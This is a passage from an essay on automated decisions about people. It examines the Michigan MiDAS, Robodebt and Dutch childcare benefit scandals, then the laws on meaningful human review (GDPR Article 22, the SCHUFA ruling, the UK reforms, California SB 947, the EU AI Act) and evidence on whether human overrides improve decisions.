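| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | Software alone | 93% |
| Interim review, May 2017 | 14,454 | Software, with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| Final review, August 2017 | 40,195 | Software alone | 85% |
| Final review, August 2017 | 22,589 | Software, then an investigator | 44% |

The first row is based on the count of 20,965 reversals in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the interim figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

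People usually quote the 93 per cent figure, but the 85 per cent figure covers nearly twice as many cases, so it is the fair one to compare with the 44 per cent. If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the agency reversed roughly three-quarters of the remainder.

Neither number is the share of people who owed nothing. According to the agency, claimants in most of the reversals had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, the agency lacked the weekly wage records to prove its case. The distinction between fraud and a mistake still matters greatly to someone facing a penalty of four times the debt.

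The 41-point gap also doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because the agency didn't assign cases to them at random and may have sent them the ones with better evidence. The agency also left out 4,955 cases that appeals had already resolved. The boundary between the groups moved too, since the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May and 22,589 in August. I expect human involvement helped somewhat, but nearly 10,000 findings that an investigator had handled still did not stand.

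### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The government wanted to find people who had under-reported their earnings, but the tax office's figures showed income for a whole year. Robodebt, which began in 2015, estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the annual figure by 26, a method the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The method fails when a person's earnings vary, because the average doesn't show what they earned in each fortnight.

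Suppose a student earns $13,000 in a year by working full-time for ten fortnights at $1,300 each. In the other sixteen fortnights, she claims benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. Robodebt would average her income over the year to $500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden $8,000 while claiming. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, Robodebt would bill her $175 for each of the sixteen fortnights, or $2,800 in all, although she owes nothing.

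Averaging is accurate for someone whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits have irregular work. An expert adviser to the later Royal Commission wrote on the policy site Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The software invited each person to prove the inference wrong, and if they could not, the agency demanded repayment. Officials therefore no longer had to establish what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. The claims went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to look for payslips that were more than five years old. By late 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Over its life it raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, a total given in Mortgage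 Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. (Amounts here are in Australian dollars.)

In 2014, before the scheme existed, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal. When newspapers and claimants began to complain, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The Commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

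Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous individual appeals while the scheme continued for everyone else. The government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, about five years after the first warning. It stopped after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method did not comply with the law.

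An Australian public inquiry called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It found that the method breached the Social Security Act, frequently gave inaccurate results, and caused people suffering. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

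The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish its business rules, give people a clear route to review, and consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and for senior officials to learn of significant tribunal rulings. It said staff should consider a person's circumstances before starting to recover a debt, but none of its 57 recommendations requires a person to decide every case.

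The government has compensated victims in stages. In 2020 it settled a class action, cancelled the debts based on averaged income, and promised to return what it had collected. Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as social services minister, apologised as prime minister that June. A court approved the latest settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion. In August the firm that financed the lawsuit took a dispute about its share to the appeals court, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

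About 125,000 people are due compensation from this settlement, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes the plan to exempt the payouts from tax and from the income tests for benefits. In September 2026, Parliament passed the bill this required, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without the bill, the payouts could have counted as income.

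Individuals have faced much lighter consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. The Anti-Corruption Commission sent nobody to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

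### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit case went badly even though people were involved in the decisions. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk-classification model, trained on earlier applications, to score new ones for the chance that something was wrong. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, and the model did not set anyone's debt.

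Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of fraud or error. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The official who received a file knew the parent was under suspicion but got no explanation of the score. Reviewers often defer to a machine even when they have more information than these officials had.

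Families also came under suspicion without the model, when fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and treated all of an agency's customers as suspects. In 2014 one team stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, without first examining each family's case. People made this decision, but it had the same defect as averaging, because it applied a fact about a group to each member.

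The authority's strict reading of the law then magnified errors. A parent who could not prove payment of a small part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials who thought this absurd had little room to ask for less. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict reading until October 2019. Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified the parent from an ordinary payment plan.

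The families' lawyer, the National Ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament noticed that the Dutch tax authority had treated families in Eindhoven wrongly. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, reached the same conclusion in a 2017 memo and wrote that it should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, more than six years after the families lost their benefits. The committee found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts.

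The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its handling of applicants' nationality. Parents became entitled to at least €30,000 each, but the state was still processing their claims in 2025.

Many officials processed the files, but no one owned the decisions. The officials' involvement didn't give parents a reason for suspicion that they could answer or someone who had to listen to them, and it didn't bring the power to set a proportionate debt. Palmen's memo is the best evidence that human involvement had value, since a model would not have written it, but it could help the families only if someone with authority acted on it.

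### What the missing human caused

The three cases share most of their causes, and the absence of a person is the one that they do not share.

| Cause | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody examined the individual case | In most findings | In most debts that rested on averaging | No, officials handled files |
| Bad law, or a bad reading of it | Findings of fraud without evidence of intent | A method that breached the Social Security Act | Repayment of a full year's benefit for a small shortfall |
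| Bad data | Wages spread over weeks, out-of-date addresses | Annual income spread over fortnights | Nationality as a risk factor, suspicion of whole groups |
| Reversed burden of proof | Silence counted as fraud | Recipients had to disprove the debt | Parents had to document every payment |

Michigan's interim review makes it possible to roughly separate these causes. Among findings with staff involvement, the agency traced 72 per cent of the reversals to its practice of averaging wages over a quarter. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13 per cent instead of 47.5. Most of the errors that remained despite staff involvement therefore came from a rule about evidence. Staff decisions may also have contributed to these errors, because a determined investigator could have phoned the employer and asked for weekly wages, although the agency noted that employers often didn't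 supply them.

In Michigan, the lack of a human decision-maker mattered most in judging intent. A conversation can help distinguish a lie from a misread form, but the automated process did not include one. A person could also have asked why the agency's letters kept coming back.

In Robodebt, by contrast, having a person review each notice under the same instructions would have produced the same unlawful debts more slowly, because a clerk who divides $13,000 by 26 also gets $500. The slower pace would have helped somewhat. Officials could hardly have sent 20,000 such notices a week, and those who had to defend the sums to claimants might have complained earlier and more loudly. But the student needed a rule that required the agency to find out when she had worked.

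These cases became famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often automated decisions fail. The 85 per cent figure also isn't an estimate of the error rate of a modern credit model, which has little in common with a rule that treats an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. But the way the agencies used their software is relevant to machine learning, because a lender can also act on limited data, leave the applicant to prove the score wrong, and require its staff to follow the output.

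A learned model's mistakes are harder to correct than Robodebt's. Robodebt made the same mistake in every case, so a single tribunal ruling contained everything the government needed to know. A learned model's mistakes may follow no rule that anyone can read, and one successful appeal may reveal very little about the next applicant's case. The people it harms are also harder to find. People in Michigan knew that something had happened when their tax refunds disappeared, but a creditworthy applicant who is refused a loan may assume the bank was right.

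Michigan has since passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The law would probably have stopped the findings that the software made by itself at night. It might not have helped Davison, because many employees' names appeared in the file.

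## When the law requires a person to decide

Michigan's new law and the European Union's main rule on automated decisions both cover only decisions made "solely" by a computer. An organisation can try to avoid such a rule by adding a person to the process, so lawmakers and courts have had to say how much that person must do.

### A test in four questions

The most practical version of the legal test is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The UK rules grew out of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so most of the test works in both places. It comes down to four questions:

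1. Does the system make a decision about a person?
2. Does the decision have a legal effect on that person, or a similarly significant one?
3. Did a human take part before the decision took effect?
4. Did that human do enough for their part to count?

If the first two answers are yes and either of the others is no, the law treats the decision as made by the machine alone.

The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion that follows some analysis and may influence what happens to someone or engage their rights. A lettings platform makes one when it weighs a person's rental history and bars them from expensive homes. A payment system that rejects a type of card does not, because the business chose in advance which cards to take. A government could use this distinction to argue that Robodebt made no decisions, since it also applied a rule that people had set in advance and the software only did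 the arithmetic. A good reply is that Robodebt inferred what each person had earned in each fortnight, which is a judgement about that person, but the ICO's guidance doesn't settle the point.

Effects are usually easier to classify. Refusing a benefit, setting a tax bill and issuing a fine are all legal effects. The ICO's examples of similarly significant effects include the automatic refusal of an online credit application, while a film recommendation normally does not qualify. The same decision can matter far more to one person than to another, as the refused loan did to the nurse who lost her flat. The ICO says that an organisation that can't reliably identify who would be more seriously affected should apply the legal safeguards to everyone.

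On the third question, timing matters most, because the person must act while the result can still change. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement in the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and nobody looks at a case unless the customer complains. The later review may help the customer, but the original decision was still automated.

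For their involvement to count, the person must assess the case early enough to affect the outcome and have the discretion and authority to change it. They must also understand how the system works and where it fails, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough for the cases nobody checked. It also expects a record of what the person did.

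Meaningful human involvement is the legal idea that a person must really consider a case and be able to change the result. One of the ICO's examples of it is rather generous. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. But a manager who reads only the clocking-in data can confirm that the employee was late without learning why.

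At the lender, an officer who reads each file and can approve it freely would pass. An officer who can refuse with one click but needs a manager's consent to approve probably wouldn't. The risk manager who watches refusal rates and the committee that sets the cut-off both fail, however skilled they are, because neither considers the individual applicant.

### Why a token reviewer is tempting

If an officer spent twenty minutes on each of the lender's 1,000 recommended refusals a month, the reviews would take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. A clerk who clicked "confirm" every ten seconds would finish in under three hours. If the law accepted both as human decisions, the lender could use the clerk to avoid the rules on automated decisions at very little expense.

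A clerk who only glances at a machine's refusal could leave the applicant worse off than if there were no clerk at all. People subject to a machine-only decision usually have a right to ask for human review and to contest the result. An applicant whose refusal a clerk looked at for ten seconds could lose those rights because a human had supposedly reviewed it already.

*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) connects this problem to Ben Wagner's 2019 term "quasi-automation", which describes systems in which people serve as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism". Wagner warned that rules for purely automated decisions do not apply when people rubber-stamp the decisions. That is true when any human involvement is enough to exempt a decision. The GDPR and the UK rules try to avoid the problem by taking into account what the human did. California's rules also cover decisions in which a machine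 plays the main part, and the EU's AI Act regulates certain systems whether or not a person makes the final decision.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban, so it binds organisations even if nobody objects.

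The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. EU law therefore does not always require a person to decide before the software does. For example, a lender that could show its automatic refusals were necessary for making loan contracts could let the software refuse all 1,000 applicants and have an officer consider only those who objected.

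Article 22 doesn't define how much human involvement takes a decision outside its ban. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), describes guidelines from European data protection authorities that require human intervention to be meaningful rather than a "token gesture". Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

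The Court of Justice considered a different way of avoiding the rule in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency how it had arrived at her score, it explained the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

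SCHUFA knew how its score worked but said it made no decision. If the court had accepted this, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how the score worked. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions and must give the applicant meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that this information must explain how the company actually used the person's data, and that a regulator or court should weigh any claim of trade secrecy.

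The ruling makes a token reviewer at the lender less useful. If a clerk confirms every low score, that is good evidence that the lender draws strongly on the score, which brings the score under Article 22 even though a person signed the refusal. The ruling can also apply to a company that the applicant has never dealt with.

A hard question remains about reviewers who are doing their job. Suppose an officer reads every file carefully, has full authority to approve, and still agrees with the score 98 per cent of the time. The officer's involvement is meaningful under the ICO's criteria, which concern what the officer does and can do, but it looks like reliance under a test of how closely outcomes follow the score. Frequent agreement alone can't settle the matter, since a careful officer would often agree with an accurate model. The court did not need to decide how to treat genuine review,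 because the case concerned lenders for whom the score nearly always determined the result.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package of amendments. They now have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing text applies until a new law takes effect.

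### The Uber fine

The largest penalty for breaking Article 22 went to Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts, cutting them off from their work, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

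The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the CNIL, the French regulator, through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and to temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of these, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

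Uber disputes this, and *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, describes its position. Uber's systems suspended drivers flagged for taking needless detours or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. The company called the fine disproportionate, partly because low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't measure the full scope of the case. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment on the fine.

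The two sides disagree about whether a person reviewed the permanent deactivations, a question of fact that Uber's records should help to settle. The dispute over the brief suspensions is partly about another part of the test, whether the effect on drivers was significant. Uber argues that the effect was small, and the regulators reply that a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything through Uber. A suspension of an hour on a quiet morning may be trivial, but one that lasts a week could leave a driver unable to pay the rent.

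The authority found no human involvement at all, so its decision doesn't show how much human review the law requires. An earlier ruling, by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, comes closer to showing this. It concerned drivers whom Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had taken part in those decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

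### The UK rules and the duty to inquire

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* confirms that all of the Act's data protection changes are now in force.

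Under Article 22A, a decision is machine-only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, even if a token reviewer signs it off. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The ICO explains that profiling can be so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge its results.

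The new articles also relax the old ban, so a UK organisation may now automate significant decisions in most cases. Restrictions remain where it uses sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion, or relies on a legal basis called "recognised legitimate interest". For any significant machine-only decision, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

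A UK lender that uses only financial data can therefore refuse all 1,000 applicants automatically if it provides the safeguards. This gives it less incentive to add a token reviewer, who would only spare it from having to provide the safeguards. An agency that scores people using health data has a stronger incentive, because its machine-only decisions remain unlawful unless it meets a narrow exception.

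The Act doesn't define "meaningful", as the law firm Kennedys points out in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations describing cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out the ten-second click or to declare a fairly thin review sufficient. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU. The ICO had already suggested something similar in older guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, which tells organisations to find the step that "overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person.

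Public officials in the UK also have a much older duty to inform themselves before making a decision. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the education secretary in a dispute with Tameside council. After a change of political control, the council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but he ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish them. He could do this only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock wrote that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

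This Tameside duty applies when an official signs what an AI system recommends, and it doesn't depend on the word "solely". A public body can't avoid it by adding a human signature, because the duty concerns what the decision-maker found out before deciding. A British official who received a risk score with no reasons, as Dutch officials did in the childcare benefits scandal, would have to ask whether the score and the file were enough to answer the legal question, and look further if they weren't.

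The duty binds public bodies but not private lenders. Courts largely let officials decide how much to inquire, and intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A claimant who wins often gets only a fresh decision, which may be the same as the first.

A 2020 case about a related duty suggests how judges might treat a vendor's secrecy. South Wales Police had used facial recognition software to look for wanted people in crowds. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality, and the Court of Appeal held that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The court understood the commercial reasons but said they did not relieve the police of their own duty. It also said it was not enough that officers checked each match before acting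 on it, partly because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate its output. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

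Covering primary reliance closes part of the gap that Wagner described, since a clerk's click no longer ends the employer's duties. But employers can still dispute what counts as primary reliance. An employer may claim that the system was only one factor because its manager also considered a personnel file. If that claim holds, the duty to corroborate never arises. *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, discussed a similar bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 and noted that there was no clear guidance on the boundary between sole and primary reliance.

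SB 947 deals with this partly through the burden of proof. In proceedings over these duties, once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible because the employer holds the records. Unfortunately, the clause refers to a system used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the main duties concern discipline and termination, so an employer could argue that the burden doesn't shift in termination cases.

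The more serious weakness is that the law lets a manager corroborate a system's output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a worker because her scanner was idle for three hours. A manager can open the scanner log, see three idle hours and confirm the recommendation. If he had spoken to her, he might have learned that the conveyor belt had broken down. Interviews, work product and personnel files are also acceptable evidence, but the employer doesn't have to use them. A stricter, earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation" whenever a system had helped with the decision, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, *SB 947*.

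The legislature weakened other parts too. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that lawmakers removed a right for workers to sue for damages. They also changed "worker" to "employee" and dropped deactivation from most of the text, so drivers like those in the Uber case may well have no protection. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 300 people without proper review would owe $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, although the law also mentions punitive damages in court actions.

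A dismissed employee will at least receive a written notice. It must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It must also give contact details for a human who can say more, though this needn't be the person who reviewed the decision.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which is separate from the GDPR, classifies systems by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, hiring and dismissing workers, and deciding who gets public benefits. A system on the list normally stays high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only prepare files, but this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, such as a model that scores loan applicants.

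Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Depending on the risks, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

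Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This should make it harder for the lender to hand the task to a clerk who has ten seconds to review each file.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to decide each case. It requires that someone be able to override the system, and a developer can satisfy much of it by providing good instructions and a working override button, even if nobody uses the button. Depending on the risks, a lender might also meet the Act's requirements by having a person on the loop to monitor the system. The GDPR would still treat that arrangement as machine-only, so the lender has to satisfy both laws.

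None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, credit, education and policing. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties are postponed until 2028.

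| Rule | What it covers | What the person must do | How it deals with a token reviewer | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Machine-only decisions with significant effects | Have real influence on the outcome | Token involvement doesn't count, and a score can itself be the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Machine-only decisions with significant effects | Be meaningfully involved | The statute defines "solely" by the lack of meaningful involvement | 5 February 2026 |
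| Tameside duty | Decisions by UK public bodies | Take reasonable steps to get the relevant information | The duty still applies when a human signs | 1976 |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based solely or primarily on a system | Corroborate the output | Primary reliance triggers duties, and the employer has the burden of proof | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems | Be able to understand and override the system | Adding a reviewer doesn't remove the system from the Act | 2 December 2027 |

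None of these rules requires a decision owner in the full sense. Article 26 comes closest, because it requires the deployer to choose particular people and give them authority, but those people need not answer to the applicant. Legal penalties fall mainly on organisations. The Dutch authority fined Uber rather than a manager, and Michigan paid its claimants without any official having to pay. An institution that wants a decision owner will usually have to create the role itself.

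### What the UK's human rights committee found

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, examined these problems in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. It heard evidence that AI systems had flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wants clearer and stronger rules in the UK GDPR, even though the new articles had been in force for only seven months when it reported.

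The committee's request can be read as asking for what Article 22A already provides, since that article requires human involvement to be meaningful. But an applicant has no easy way to find out what a reviewer did. The committee found that people often don't know an AI system has played a part in a decision about them, which makes the decision hard to challenge. A strict definition of human involvement helps only if someone can check whether the organisation met it. The ICO advises organisations to keep a record of each review, but so far only in draft guidance.

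The committee also criticised how the law divides responsibility between companies. UK law applies mainly when someone puts an AI system to use, and the committee found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources than developers, and are not in the best position to spot risks or prevent harm. Under the Tameside duty, for example, a council official may have to inquire into a model whose developer won't answer questions.

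The committee's remedy would be a new AI law with duties for everyone in the supply chain. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers and deployers of high-risk systems would both have to carry out due diligence in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. Some systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for these duties. Under such a law, a developer that sold a credit model without testing it on self-employed people could breach its own duty, even if its contract placed all the liability on the lender.

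## Do human overrides make decisions better?

Most of these laws require that a reviewer be able to change the model's recommendation, but they don't require anyone to show that the changes are improvements. The strongest objection to human ownership is that overrides often don't improve decisions. If reviewers mostly override the model when it is right, giving them the final say harms some people in order to have someone accountable for the result. There are ways to find out whether this happens at a particular lender or court.

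### Two reviewers and a break-even rule

The lender's model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants each month, 200 of whom would repay. Reviewer A approves 120 of those 200, but also approves 80 of the 800 who would default. That leaves 80 wrongful refusals and adds 80 bad loans, so errors fall from 200 to 160. Reviewer B also approves 80 applicants who would default, but only 60 of the 200 who would repay. That leaves 140 wrongful refusals and adds 80 bad loans, so errors rise from 200 to 220.

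A's override accuracy is 60 per cent (120 out of 200), and B's is about 43 per cent (60 out of 140). Picking files at random would give 20 per cent, so B has some skill, but the lender would make fewer mistakes without B's overrides.

This count treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. To drop that assumption, let c be the cost of a wrongful refusal divided by the cost of a wrongful approval, and let p be a reviewer's override accuracy. Measured in wrongful approvals, the average override of a refusal saves p × c and costs 1 − p. It pays when

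p × c > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + c).

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) arrive at the same threshold for a judge deciding on bail. The judge should release a defendant if the chance of misconduct is no higher than the harm of a needless detention divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of misconduct after release.

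The table shows the accuracy a reviewer needs at three values of c, and the total cost of the lender's errors, again measured in wrongful approvals.

| c | Override accuracy needed | Model alone | Model with A | Model with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| 1 | 50% | 200 | 160 | 220 |
| 3 | 25% | 600 | 320 | 500 |

At c = 0.5, the lender should let neither reviewer override refusals. At c = 1 it should let only A do so, and at c = 3 it should let both. To refuse someone the model would accept, the required accuracy is c/(1 + c). At c = 3 that is 75 per cent, so a lender that worries a lot about wrongful refusals should make it easy to override the model's refusals and hard to override its approvals.

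Override accuracy doesn't count the good customers whose refusals a reviewer fails to overturn. If the system wrongly refuses 200 people, an officer who approves only five obvious cases may score 100 per cent and leave the other 195 refused. The lender therefore has to look at the number of overrides as well.

A high c can also make almost any override look worthwhile. If c were above 4, approving all 1,000 applicants would cost less than refusing them, and a reviewer who picked files at random would pass the test. Lowering the cut-off would then be more sensible. The same problem can arise less obviously with B. Suppose 63 of the 140 highest-scoring refused applicants would repay. If the lender lowered its cut-off to approve those 140, it would approve three more good customers than B does and make three fewer bad loans. B would pass the break-even test at c = 3 but add nothing the model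 couldn't do alone. A fair test compares the reviewer with the model at the same number of approvals.

### Judges against the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. In each case an algorithm scored the defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

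It is hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions because nobody observes how detained defendants would have behaved if released, a problem called selective labels. Angelova and colleagues worked around it in three steps.

1. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released just over 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gave an estimate of what would have happened if the court had released everyone, a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent.
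2. They repeated the exercise for only those defendants below a certain risk score, then for other scores. This gave them the misconduct rate to expect if the algorithm alone had released any given share of defendants.
3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who is simply more lenient than the algorithm's designers therefore loses nothing in the comparison. Only a judge who picks the wrong people to release does.

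By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. On average they raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though that figure has a wide margin of error. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm.

The 90 per cent figure is the share of judges who underperformed, not the share of overrides that were wrong, and the study doesn't give an override accuracy to use in the lender's rule. The figure depends on extending those lines. Without the random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could only have calculated a range for the share, from 0 to 98 per cent, by assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant. But the result barely changed when they varied the method. When they more cautiously extended each line only as far as the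 most lenient judge, at least 87 per cent still underperformed.

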